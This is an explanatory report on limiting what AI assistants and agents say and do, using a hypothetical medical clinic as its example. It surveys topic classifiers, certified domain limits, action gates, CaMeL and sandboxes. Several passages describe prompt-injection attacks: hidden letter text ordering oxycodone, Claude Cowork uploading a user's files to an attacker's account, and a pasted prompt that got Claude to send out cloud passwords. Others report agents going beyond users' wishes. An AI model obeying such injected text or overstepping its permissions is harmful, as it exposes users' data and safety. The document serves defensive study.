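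Fine-tuning taught the model to decline requests for maths and programs, but not everything else outside its job. The operator's rule was to refuse anything outside that job by default, but the training examples amounted to a list of things to refuse. Fine-tuning worked much better on new subjects when the examples covered a wider range. Yunis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with fine-tuning or a classifier unless varied examples are hard to get. Most of the methods worked with as few as 128 examples.

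Circuit breaking needs less variety, but small changes in its settings can ruin it. A model treated this way also often "refuses" by repeating the same fragment of text, so an operator would have to detect this and substitute a polite reply.

The team also attacked the trained models, for instance by adding a false system prompt that assigned the model the off-topic job. Circuit breaking and the classifier held up better than fine-tuning. This may be because fine-tuning changed the model's internal numbers only towards the end of a request, while circuit breaking changed them throughout. But Yunis and colleagues concluded that "none of these methods are even close to perfect" under attack. Results varied widely between tasks, so the exact ranking in the table may not hold for another assistant.

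### Classifiers that screen requests

A separate classifier can work with any model, including one that the clinic can't retrain. NeMo Guardrails, a widely used toolkit, turns each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looks for the most similar stored examples, as *OneShield* (2025) explains.

Developers of a new service have few real off-topic requests to learn from, so they often get a language model to invent some. *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024) used invented conversations with distractions inserted to train models to stay on topic. Its main weakness was that these distractions were less natural and easier to spot than ones written by people.

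In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) of JPMorgan Chase tried to make the invented requests more realistic. They had one model write off-topic requests for a help chatbot about cash management. A second model tried to distinguish these from real customers' requests and explained its judgments, and a third used the explanations to improve the first model's instructions. The researchers then trained a small classifier on 250 real requests and 250 invented ones, and tested it on 200 real requests, 46 of them off-topic.

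The classifier scored 0.66 on macro F1, a measure that gives equal weight to how well a classifier identifies legitimate and off-topic requests. GPT-5.2, working from written instructions, scored 0.45. But the classifier's accuracy was only 76%, and a filter that let everything through would have scored 77%, because 154 of the 200 requests were legitimate. The classifier's two scores imply that it caught roughly half of the off-topic requests and blocked about 15% of the legitimate ones. This is much worse than most results on invented questions. The comparison may also be unfair to GPT-5.2, because another language model wrote its instructions and a careful person might have written better ones.

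An operator can at least put a limit on false rejections. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, built a gate that reads a model's internal numbers after it has processed a request but before it starts to answer. The gate gives each request a score for how off-topic it looks. The operator runs *M* legitimate requests through it and sets the threshold so that only a small share *ε* of them score above it. If future legitimate requests resemble those *M*, then

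*P*(the gate rejects a legitimate request) ≤ *ε* + 1/(*M* + 1)

With 999 requests and a target of 5%, the limit is 5.1%.

This guarantee doesn't cover off-topic requests that get through, which are more common when the permitted and forbidden subjects are similar. With Llama 2 as the underlying model, the gate separated travel questions from banking ones almost perfectly. Li and colleagues then tested banking requests alone, allowing 38 kinds and forbidding 39. To catch 95% of the forbidden requests, the gate had to reject 18% of the legitimate ones. The clinic's situation is more like the second test, because questions about medicines are so similar to questions about diagnosis.

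### A guarantee against every prompt

None of these methods limits what a determined attacker can achieve. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing so by proving an upper limit on the probability of a forbidden answer.

Emde and colleagues start by dividing all possible texts into three groups. The target domain contains what the assistant is meant to write, such as answers to health questions. The forbidden set, *F*, contains texts outside the target domain that the operator wants to prevent. Everything else is off-topic but not worth guarding against, such as a harmless sentence repeated three times. They suggest deciding what belongs in *F* by asking whether an attacker would want the text and whether it could hurt anyone. Advice on tax fraud clearly belongs there. A love poem is harmless, but an operator might still include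 poems because so many people ask for them and each one costs money to generate.

Let *M*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the system responds to prompt *x* with exactly the answer *y*. A certificate for *y* is a number *ε*ᵧ such that

*M*(*y* | *x*) ≤ *ε*ᵧ for every possible prompt *x*

The limit holds for every prompt, including jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet. The system has a domain certificate at level *ε* if this limit is at most *ε* for every answer in *F*.

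To get such a certificate, Emde and colleagues use a method called VALID, which combines two models. The first, *L*, is an ordinary capable language model that writes the answers. The second, *G*, is a small guide model that developers train from scratch on text from the target domain and nothing else, which is data filtering taken to its extreme. The guide never writes to the user. It only calculates how probable an answer is as a piece of in-domain text, and it doesn't receive the prompt, so an attacker can't manipulate it directly. VALID works as follows:

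1. *L* writes an answer *y*, which is *N* tokens long, to the prompt *x*.
2. The software calculates *L*(*y* | *x*), the probability of *L* giving that answer to that prompt, and *G*(*y*), the guide's probability for the same text.
3. If log₂(*L*(*y* | *x*) / *G*(*y*)) ≤ *kN*, the user receives the answer. The operator chooses *k*, and a lower value is stricter.
4. Otherwise, *L* tries again. After *T* failed attempts, the system declines to answer.

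The threshold in step 3 grows with *N* because the gap between the two models tends to widen with every token. Without this adjustment, the check would reject long answers merely for being long.

VALID therefore applies a scope boundary to finished answers. It guarantees that

*M*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) · *T* · *G*(*y*)

The proof is short. An answer *y* passes the check only if *L*(*y* | *x*) is at most 2^(*kN*) · *G*(*y*). If *L*(*y* | *x*) is higher than that, the check always blocks *y*, so the probability of returning it is zero. Otherwise, each attempt produces *y* with a probability of at most 2^(*kN*) · *G*(*y*), and making *T* attempts multiplies this bound by at most *T*.

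This makes attacks harder because a prompt that tells *L* to repeat a forbidden sentence makes *L* almost certain to write it, which raises the ratio and gets the sentence blocked. An attacker has to find a prompt that makes the forbidden answer likely enough to appear but not so likely that it fails the check.

Suppose an answer about tax fraud is 20 tokens long, with *k* = 5 and *T* = 1, so that 2^(*kN*) is 2¹⁰⁰. If the guide gives each token a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, *G*(*y*) is 2⁻²⁰⁰ and the bound is 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10³⁰. If the guide instead gives each token a probability of 2⁻⁴, or one in 16, *G*(*y*) is 2⁻⁸⁰ and the bound is 2²⁰, or about a million, which is no limit because no probability can exceed 1. With these settings, the certificate limits an answer only if the guide's average probability per token is below 2⁻⁵, or one in 32.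 A dangerous answer about ibuprofen could easily exceed that, because it reads like any other medical text.

### The medical test

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. For the medical test, *L* was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the guide had 184 million. They trained the guide on about 200,000 questions and answers from PubMedQA, a biomedical research dataset, and then on *L*'s own answers to similar questions. Training took about two hours on eight high-end processors. The off-topic answers came from a general reading-comprehension dataset with the medical subjects removed.

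A PubMedQA question counted as correct only if *L* chose the right option and the check also accepted the full written answer supplied with the dataset.

| Certificate level *ε* | PubMedQA score | Share of *L*'s correct results lost |
|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 73.4% | – |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% | 9% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% | 35% |

The false rejection rate at 10⁻⁵ was 15% in a separate measurement on medical answers, which included answers whether or not *L* had chosen the right option. The 35% in the last row is a rough estimate of the rate at 10⁻¹⁰.

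A few difficult off-topic answers account for much of this loss. With *k* set so that the check rejected 10% of legitimate answers, 95% of the off-topic answers already had individual limits below 10⁻¹⁰. A domain certificate must also cover the other 5%, which requires a much stricter setting.

Giving *L* five attempts instead of one roughly halved false rejections at most settings, while the bound became only five times looser. More attempts take more computing, though, and they help only if *L* varies its answers.

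VALID did much worse on a second set of questions, from the medical and biological parts of MMLU. It scored 14.1% at *ε* = 10⁻¹⁰ and only 37.1% even at *ε* = 1, which limits nothing. Emde and colleagues found that the guide gave many of these exam questions a low probability because their wording differs from PubMedQA's, and they expect that training it on exam-style questions would help. The guide seems to have learned the style of one dataset as much as the subject of medicine. A clinic would similarly need a guide trained on text that resembles its own patients' conversations, and it may not have such text when the service opens.

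### What the certificate leaves out

Emde and colleagues suggest how an operator could choose *ε*. A service that answers 10 requests a second handles about 315 million a year, so if it can tolerate one forbidden answer a year, it needs an *ε* of around 10⁻⁹. This calculation is correct for one particular answer, but there may be billions of ways to word the same advice on tax fraud. Even if the probability of each wording is limited to 10⁻⁹, the service could still be almost certain to produce one of them.

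Adding up the bounds for every forbidden answer of length *N* gives a limit on the total:

*P*(any forbidden answer of length *N*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) · *T* · *G*(*F*_N)

Here *G*(*F*_N) is the guide's probability of writing any of those answers. With the settings from the tax-fraud example, this probability would have to be below about 10⁻⁴⁰ to bring the total below 10⁻¹⁰. A small language model seems unlikely to be that reliable, and nobody can list all of *F* to check. The bound is an upper limit, so the actual risk may still be tiny, but the certificate doesn't prove that it is.

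Some later methods do limit the total, but they have other weaknesses. *C-SafeGen* (2026) caps a system's overall risk of unsafe output, but a classifier decides what counts as unsafe, so the cap's reliability depends on the classifier's accuracy. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) limits the share of attacks that a checking model misses. That guarantee applies only while the inputs resemble the calibration data, and it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the checker. VALID's guarantee holds against such attackers, but it covers only one answer at a time.

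Since *F* is too large to list, Emde and colleagues calculate the domain certificate from a sample of off-topic answers. For the medical test, they removed answers that weren't clearly off-topic and focused on those with at least ten tokens. These choices make sense for testing the method, but they leave out the borderline cases that would give a clinic the most trouble.

Another weakness is that the guide does not see the prompt. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax assistant that answers "Once a year" when asked how often a tax report is due. The guide would also accept this answer if the user had asked how often to shower. In the clinic, "twice a day with food" may be right for one drug and harmful for another. Developers can reduce the problem by training *L* to repeat the subject in its answer, since a tax guide would assign a low probability to a sentence about showering. Showing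 the guide the prompt would be more direct, but attackers could then manipulate the guide too, and the proof would no longer hold.

Even an assistant guaranteed to stay on topic could give wrong answers. The guide is a small model that captures little of a text's meaning, and Emde and colleagues expect that it mostly can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. "You can take ibuprofen with this blood thinner" and "You can't take ibuprofen with this blood thinner" would probably get almost the same score. The clinic would still need to check the medical advice separately.

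## How can an agent's actions be limited?

An assistant that stays on the subject of medicines can still request the wrong drug or send a record to the wrong person, so its actions need separate limits. Limits on actions are in one way easier to set than limits on answers, because ordinary software can check a tool call against a list.

### A gate between the model and its tools

The standard design is a reference monitor, a component outside the model through which every action must pass. The idea comes from James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, apply it to agents that read untrusted documents, have access to private data and can act on the outside world. They argue that training can make attacks on such agents rarer but can't be guaranteed to stop them, because nothing in the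 text a model receives proves who wrote which part.

Their gate uses a "finite action calculus", which has four parts:

- *A*, a finite list of action types
- *T*, the kinds of value that each action accepts
- *P*, the policy rules
- *σ*, a fixed function that takes an action, its values and the context (such as who is signed in) and returns "allow" or "deny"

For the clinic, *A* might contain four actions: read a record, book an appointment, message the pharmacist and request a refill. A refill request takes a patient number, a drug from the clinic's list, and a supply of 30, 60 or 90 days. The patient must be the one signed in, and the record must show a current prescription for the drug.

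Suppose patient 4471 asks for more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug on the list.

1. **Propose.** The model writes RequestRefill(4471, lisinopril, 90).
2. **Decide.** The gate checks that the drug and the number of days are permitted values, looks up who is signed in and what the record shows, and returns "allow".
3. **Execute.** A small trusted program, called an adapter, converts the request into the pharmacy's format and sends it. The model never writes to the pharmacy directly.

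The next day, the same patient uploads a referral letter. Someone has hidden an instruction in it, in white text on a white background, to order oxycodone, an opioid. The model follows the instruction and writes RequestRefill(4471, oxycodone, 90). Oxycodone isn't on the list, so the gate returns "deny" without having to identify the letter as an attack. It logs the attempt, and the pharmacy receives nothing.

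Some designs can narrow a proposed action as well as admit it or refuse it with a reason. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) calls this arrangement "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". For example, the clinic's gate could cut a 90-day request to 30 days for a drug that needs closer supervision.

### What the guarantee assumes

Bhattarai and Vu state a theorem about the gate: whatever the model writes, the system will never execute an action outside *A*, or one for which *σ* returns "deny". The theorem follows almost directly from its conditions, which are that the function is deterministic, contains no language model and handles every action. The hard part is meeting those conditions and writing the right rules. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a failure of each kind.

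The first involved actions that bypassed the gate. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs on the developer's own computer and prompts the developer to confirm that they trust a folder before it works there. But it used to load the folder's settings at startup, before the prompt appeared, and those settings could contain a command to run. A developer who opened an attacker's project therefore ran the attacker's command before agreeing to anything. Anthropic received three reports of flaws like this between mid-2025 and January 2026, and fixed them by loading the settings only after the developer agrees.

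In the other case, every action went through the gate, but the rule was too broad. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, could connect only to approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own, which the product needs to function. An attacker's file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The gate allowed the upload because it checked only the address. Anthropic now blocks any request to that address without the session's own credentials. It concluded that approving an address means approving every function that anyone can reach there.

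Even with the right rules, the guarantee covers only whether an action is authorised. Bhattarai and Vu point out that a person who is allowed to send email can still send harmful email, and permitted actions can also cause harm in combination.

Bhattarai and Vu answer the common objection that a finite list of actions is too restrictive for practical work. They argue that the operator can extend the list to cover any legitimate use, as long as it never includes free-form execution. This is a reasonable answer for a clinic, but a programming agent's main tool is the command line, which is free-form execution. Their performance targets for the gate, which are not measured results, include false rejections below 5% and a loss of less than 10% in task success.

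### Blocking with an explanation

An agent may not know what to do after a call is refused. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, saw agents repeatedly propose the same blocked call and never finish the task. Their system adds advice to each refusal. It also handles rules about the order of actions, which a plain list can't express.

In their main example, a company requires its travel agent to check the distance of a trip before booking it. A similar rule for the clinic might require a check for drug interactions before a refill. In the logic that Anand and colleagues use, it would read

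¬refill(*p*, *d*) W checked(*p*, *d*)

The W means "weak until". The software blocks a refill of drug *d* for patient *p* until the assistant has made the check. If the assistant never makes it, the refill stays blocked. The software tracks each patient and drug separately, so a check on one drug doesn't allow a refill of another.

Some calls break no rule immediately but leave no permitted way to finish the task. To find them, MENTOR treats the task as a game in which the agent chooses calls and its environment determines the results. Before the agent starts, MENTOR marks every call that would make a violation unavoidable. If the agent proposes one, MENTOR returns the relevant rule and an acceptable call. The agent also can't declare the task finished while a required step remains.

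This makes the gate more useful but weakens its guarantee. A language model translates the company's manual into formal rules, and another labels free-text results while the agent works. Either can make mistakes, which is why Bhattarai and Vu's theorem excludes language models from the gate.

### Removing actions before the model chooses

Software can stop the model from choosing a forbidden action, rather than blocking the action once it is chosen. The simplest way is to leave a tool off the list that the model sees, as *KAIJU* does. Action masking goes further and removes particular choices while the model is writing.

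*The Auton Agentic AI Framework* calls the underlying idea "policy projection". Let π(*a*) be the probability that the model chooses action *a*, and let *C* be the set of permitted actions. The new probability is

π_safe(*a*) = π(*a*) / (sum of π(*c*) over every *c* in *C*) if *a* is in *C*, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a patient asks for an oxycodone refill, and the model has a 60% chance of requesting it, a 30% chance of messaging the pharmacist and a 10% chance of offering an appointment. Projection removes the refill request and raises the other two probabilities to 75% and 25%, keeping their ratio at 3 to 1.

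In practice, *Auton* applies the limit token by token, giving zero probability to tokens that would lead to a forbidden action. This can produce different behaviour from the formula. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of starting a refill request and a 10% chance of messaging the pharmacist. If it starts a refill request, it names oxycodone 99% of the time and ibuprofen, which is on the list, 1% of the time. Under the formula, it would message the pharmacist 92% of the time. A token-by-token mask lets the model start a refill request, because some refills are permitted, but then leaves ibuprofen as the only drug it can name, so the model requests ibuprofen 90% of the time. Both actions are within the rules, but the patient asked for neither, and the model gets no notice that anything was refused.

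Anand and colleagues built a blocking version and a masking version of MENTOR, so the two can be compared directly. The masking version also raises the probability of calls that advance the task. It still needs a final check because it limits each value separately and can miss a forbidden combination, such as a 90-day supply of a drug that the clinic allows for only 30 days. The table shows how often agents completed a banking task correctly and within the rules in all five attempts.

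| Model | No limits | Blocking with advice | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0% | 76% | 43% |
| Gemma 4 | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 80% | 63% |
| Qwen3.6 | 82% | 90% | 84% |

Blocking with advice also did better for all four models on healthcare tasks. In other tests, though, Llama 3.1 sometimes failed to act on written advice, and masking raised its success rate from about 5–20% to 30–60%. An operator with a capable model therefore seems better off explaining the refusal. Masking also requires access to the model's token probabilities and a separate implementation for each model.

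Those tests measured whether agents followed procedures when no one was attacking them. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tested a related method against prompt injection. The method used diffusion language models, which repeatedly refine a whole draft instead of writing one token at a time, and applied the task's rules at each round. When the software had chosen the right rules for the task, no attacks succeeded and the agents could still do their work.

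### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends the design and explains how it works. For example, a patient might ask a clinic's AI assistant to book the follow-up appointment that a referral letter recommends.

1. A "privileged" model reads the patient's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the letter, extracts the recommended date and books an appointment.
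2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the letter. The privileged model never sees it.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the letter and returns the date.
4. The software records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function uses these labels to allow or deny the call.

A sentence hidden in the letter can't add a step that emails the patient's record to a stranger, because the program already exists when the letter arrives. But it can change the date, which the program takes from the letter. The policies in step 4 are meant to catch dangerous values, for example by refusing to send a record to an address that came from a letter. They don't catch everything. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that attacks using false data instead of instructions succeeded about 23% of the time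 against CaMeL, compared with 49% against an undefended agent.

The protection can also fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, set up three agents, each with its own CaMeL. One searched a database, one sent messages and one coordinated the other two. The researchers asked the agents to summarize a set of job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. They also planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider. The coordinator correctly treated the database's contents as untrusted, but it then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent the email.

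A new version of CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In a wider test with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and 0.0% with the new version. The new version lowered the average only slightly because it was already near zero, but it closes a gap that an attacker could target deliberately.

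CaMeL's main weakness is that it plans before it has seen anything, which is manageable when the tools are predictable. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that plans for a standard set of agent tasks averaged 4.9 tool calls, while plans for operating a computer through its screen needed 19.8, or 41.1 with steps to check what was on the screen. When something unexpected happened, errors tended to build up because the plan had no branch for recovering from them.

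### Attack success and task success

Several groups have tested these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents ordinary tasks, such as banking and office work, and plants malicious instructions in the material they read. Progent, in the table below, blocks tool calls that break permission rules. The last column shows the share of tasks that agents completed without an attack.

| Test | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
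|---|---|---|---|
| *Kairos* (2026) | None | 28.3% | 87.0% |
| | Progent | 5.4% | 82.1% |
| | CaMeL | 0.4% | 40.4% |
| *SecureClaw* (2026) | Progent | at least 3.2% | 60.8% |
| | CaMeL | 0% | 29.9% |
| *AgentSys* (2026) | None | 30.7% | 63.5% |
| | CaMeL | 0% | 30.0% |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but completed about half as many tasks as Progent or an undefended agent. Blocking let a few attacks through and, in the one test that included an undefended agent, lowered task success by about five percentage points. A clinic that handles opioid prescriptions might accept CaMeL's lower completion rate, while one that only books appointments probably wouldn't.

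These results depend a good deal on the rules and the model. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), no attack got past Progent. CaMeL's effect on performance also varies. According to Wang and colleagues, CaMeL achieved provable security on 77% of the tasks in its own evaluation, but it completed only 30% to 40% of tasks in later tests by others. *AgentSys* used GPT-4o mini, a small, old model that may be bad at writing plans. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their version reduced performance less as models improved, and only modestly for the strongest. Blocking rules don't depend on the model's skill in this way, so the gap between the two designs may narrow as models improve.

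Enforcing rules on an agent's actions works better than only telling the agent the rules. In *AIRGuard*, Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built a gate that checks each action's source, target and likely side effects. On a different benchmark, the gate reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 36.3% to 5.5%. Putting the policy in the model's prompt without the gate helped only modestly.

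### What agent products limit

Commercial products mostly use simpler limits. As of April 2026, Wang and colleagues' survey found none that offered users the kind of trust labels that CaMeL depends on. Most let users limit tools, files, network connections or the whole computing environment. The products below show how much these settings vary.

| Product | What it can limit | How finely | Default |
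|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | Nothing | – | Open |
| Claude Code | Commands, folders, network | Each command, folder or website | Partial: asks before risky actions |
| Codex | Files, network | One mode for everything | Closed outside the project folder |
| Copilot CLI | Tools, folders | Each tool or folder | Closed until the user trusts a folder |
| Gemini CLI | Tool calls | Each value passed to a tool | Closed |
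| OpenClaw | Tools, network | Each agent and tool | Mixed: denies the agent's tools but allows those inside its sandbox |

Finer settings are closer to least privilege. The clinic's rule about 30, 60 or 90 days works only if the gate can check individual values. A coarse permission can also make finer limits ineffective. When a user switches Claude Code to its automatic mode, Anthropic removes any earlier permission to run all Python scripts, because a script can do almost anything a command line can.

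How hard a limit is to bypass also depends on which part of the computer enforces it. Wang and colleagues rank application-level lists as the easiest to bypass, since a software bug or an injected instruction may be enough. Bypassing the operating system's own restrictions requires a flaw in the operating system. Many products combine two or three of these layers.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the sandbox in Claude Code, which relies on the operating system to enforce two limits. The agent can change files only in the project folder, and all its internet traffic goes through a separate program that checks each destination. Both limits are needed because an agent with open internet access could send out passwords it found on the computer, and an agent that could change any file could switch off the network limits. The restrictions also apply to any program the agent starts,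 which solves the problem that command lines pose for a finite list of actions.

Cowork's sandbox is a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. It can reach only the folders the user has selected. This is a stronger barrier, but companies found that it also kept out the security software they use to monitor their computers. Anthropic now lets administrators export the agent's logs afterwards, but this doesn't let them monitor the agent live.

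### Asking a person to approve each action

Fifteen of the 21 products in the survey can pause and ask a person to approve an action. Like the practitioner in Utah's prescription pilot, this person can catch problems that no fixed rule covers. But a single programming request, such as reorganising the code that handles logins, can trigger dozens of approval prompts, one for each file change or command. After approving many harmless actions, people stop reading the prompts, a problem security researchers call approval fatigue.

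At launch, Claude Code required users to approve every command and file change, and within weeks Anthropic noticed that users were tiring of the prompts. Users approved about 93% of the prompts, so they spent most of their attention on prompts that didn't change what Claude Code did. The approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the proposed actions were probably harmless and a careful user would have approved those too.

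With the sandbox, Claude Code asks for permission only when the agent needs something outside the boundary. In Anthropic's internal use, this reduced prompts by 84%. The remaining prompts are also more likely to deserve attention. However, Anthropic hasn't published how many harmful actions people caught with and without the sandbox.

Anthropic has also tried replacing the person with a classifier, as described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Reading files and editing them within the project need no approval, while most other actions go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions that were harmless. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly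 be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. A boundary that denies the agent permission to overwrite that history prevents this, however the request is interpreted.

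Approval does not protect against an attack that deceives the person giving it. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee what looked like a routine request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt included an instruction to read the employee's cloud passwords and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have helped, either by keeping the password file out of Claude's reach or by blocking the connection to the outside address.

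Approval works best when people understand what they are approving. Programmers can usually read a command and tell what it will delete, but most office workers can't, so Anthropic gave Cowork a fixed boundary. A sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it, though, and an agent with permission to edit a folder can damage or delete any file in it. In what seems to be a compromise, experienced Claude Code users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it is working.

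## How is a boundary drawn, and how can anyone tell when it has been crossed?

Gates and sandboxes can only enforce a boundary that somebody has stated precisely enough for software to check. Makers of automated cars have worked on stating such boundaries for longer than makers of language systems. They specify in advance the conditions under which a car may drive itself, such as the type of road and the weather, and call these conditions its operational design domain.

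The term "operational design domain" comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. According to BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a domain can include limits on place, time of day and environment, and can require certain kinds of traffic or road. A car that could drive anywhere would have an unlimited domain. Standardland's *ODD* gives two examples of limited domains. The first is for a feature that drives only on controlled-access freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks. The second is for a vehicle that runs only inside a set area, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. A separate standard, outlined in iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, gives manufacturers a common classification of conditions for defining their domains.

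Under safety guidance from the University of York, developers should show that a self-driving vehicle is safe within its stated conditions and that it detects when they no longer hold. The vehicle must then reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by putting itself where the risk is lowest. Developers who can't show that the vehicle is safe within the stated conditions may have to narrow them. Stating the conditions and detecting when they no longer hold are separate tasks, and car makers have had trouble with both.

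### Crashes outside the domain and inside it

The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in 2020 that Tesla had specified where Autopilot should be used but had not built those limits into the software. Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. Tesla told owners to use it on highways with a centre divider, clear lane markings and no cross-traffic, but they could switch it on almost anywhere it detected lane markings.

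In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway in Williston, Florida. The NTSB found that Autopilot's design let the driver use it in ways that went against Tesla's own guidance. It recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers build limits into their systems. The other five described what they were doing in response, but Tesla had still not replied in 2020. By then, a second Tesla on Autopilot had hit a crossing truck in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the car's driver. That highway had more than 34 side roads and driveways within five miles. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention caused the crash, and Tesla's failure to limit where Autopilot worked contributed to it.

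Tesla argued that such limits don't apply to a system with a human supervisor, because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". This division of labour is reasonable only if drivers supervise closely. On the Williston trip, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). A light touch doesn't always register, so the true figure may be higher. When investigators asked for studies of how drivers used Autopilot, Tesla's lawyers replied that the company had no data analysis on user habits, although its cars were recording data that could have shown how often drivers left the domain.

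Ford limits the hands-free mode of its BlueCruise system to roads that it has designated, and the NTSB praised this because it doesn't rely on drivers to follow instructions. In March 2024, a Ford in this mode hit two stationary cars in a work zone in Philadelphia, killing both of their drivers. The Ford's driver was impaired, was probably using a phone and was doing about 72 mph where the limit was 45. But the work zone, with its narrowed lanes, was within BlueCruise's geographic domain, so the car had not crossed a boundary that the system could detect. The domain in Standardland's example of a freeway feature rules out roadworks, so it would have excluded the site.

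Detection can also fail because sensors often measure a substitute for the condition that matters. BlueCruise uses a camera to check that the driver is watching the road. In a test with the same model of car, investigators had a driver look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The system consistently recorded that he was looking through the windshield.

### Subjects without a measurable edge

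The clinic could write a domain for its assistant in much the same form. Software can check some of the conditions exactly but can only estimate whether others are met.

| Condition for a car | How the car checks it | Condition for the assistant | How software checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a set area | Satellite position and a map | Reads only the patient's own record | Compares the record with the sign-in |
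| Up to 25 mph | Speedometer | Requests 30, 60 or 90 days' supply | Compares the number with the list |
| Fair weather | Cameras and rain sensors | Answers only questions about medicines and the clinic | Estimates the subject from the wording |
| Attentive driver | Camera facing the driver | Deals only with patients who don't need urgent help | Estimates the patient's state from the wording |

A patient who asks whether it's safe to drink alcohol while taking an antibiotic is asking about a medicine. One who asks how much wine a week is healthy probably isn't, though two pharmacists could disagree and no test would settle it. A third patient writes that she takes sleeping pills and has been drinking more since her husband died. Her message concerns a dangerous drug interaction, which is the assistant's job, but it also concerns grief and perhaps a risk of suicide. A rule that looks for drug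 names would treat her message as routine.

Conversations also drift. A patient may start with the dose of a tablet, mention that it disturbs his sleep, and end up describing his marriage. Each message is close in subject to the one before, so a checker that reads them singly may never find one that clearly leaves the permitted subject. Some users also hide the subject on purpose, whereas nobody disguises the weather to make a self-driving car operate in heavy rain. *OffTopicEval* made off-topic questions look like part of the assistant's job, and several leading models answered them.

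The safe state is also harder to define for the assistant than for a car, which can pull over. A standard refusal would keep the assistant inside its domain but leave the bereaved patient without help. The clinic would do better to pass her to a nurse, or to a crisis line when no nurse is on duty.

How readily the assistant should stop depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the estimated probability that a message is outside the domain. Let *A* be the harm of carrying on when it is outside, and *R* the harm of stopping when it isn't. Stopping does less harm on average when *pA* is greater than (1 − *p*)*R*, which means when

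*p* > *R* / (*A* + *R*)

If refusing a genuine question about a medicine is four times as bad as helping with algebra homework, the assistant should refuse only when it is more than 80% sure that the question is off-topic. For the patient in distress, if missing a real emergency is 999 times as bad as making a nurse read a harmless conversation, the assistant should call the nurse whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds one in 1,000. A single threshold for everything "off-topic" would be badly wrong for one of these cases. The rule assumes that the probabilities are accurate, which is hard to ensure for rare emergencies.

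### Drawing the line by consequences

An organisation can avoid some arguments about subjects by sorting tasks according to what happens if the system gets them wrong. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software company, did this for an agent that handles its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

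The agent resolves about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. The employee who made the request confirms the solution, and a reviewer later audits some of these requests. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer has to approve it. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which includes changes to security and permissions.

People can agree more easily on whether a mistake is reversible than on where a subject ends. But the agent still has to read each request to classify it. Requests for access are in the first group and permission changes are in the last, although granting someone access usually means changing a permission. Dayos would need a precise rule to tell them apart, because an attacker would try to disguise one as the other.

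### Turning a boundary into claims

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power often have to write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and classified the claims that such an argument can make about AI. Several of them are claims about scope. The clinic's versions might look like this:

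| Type of claim | Example for the clinic | How to test it |
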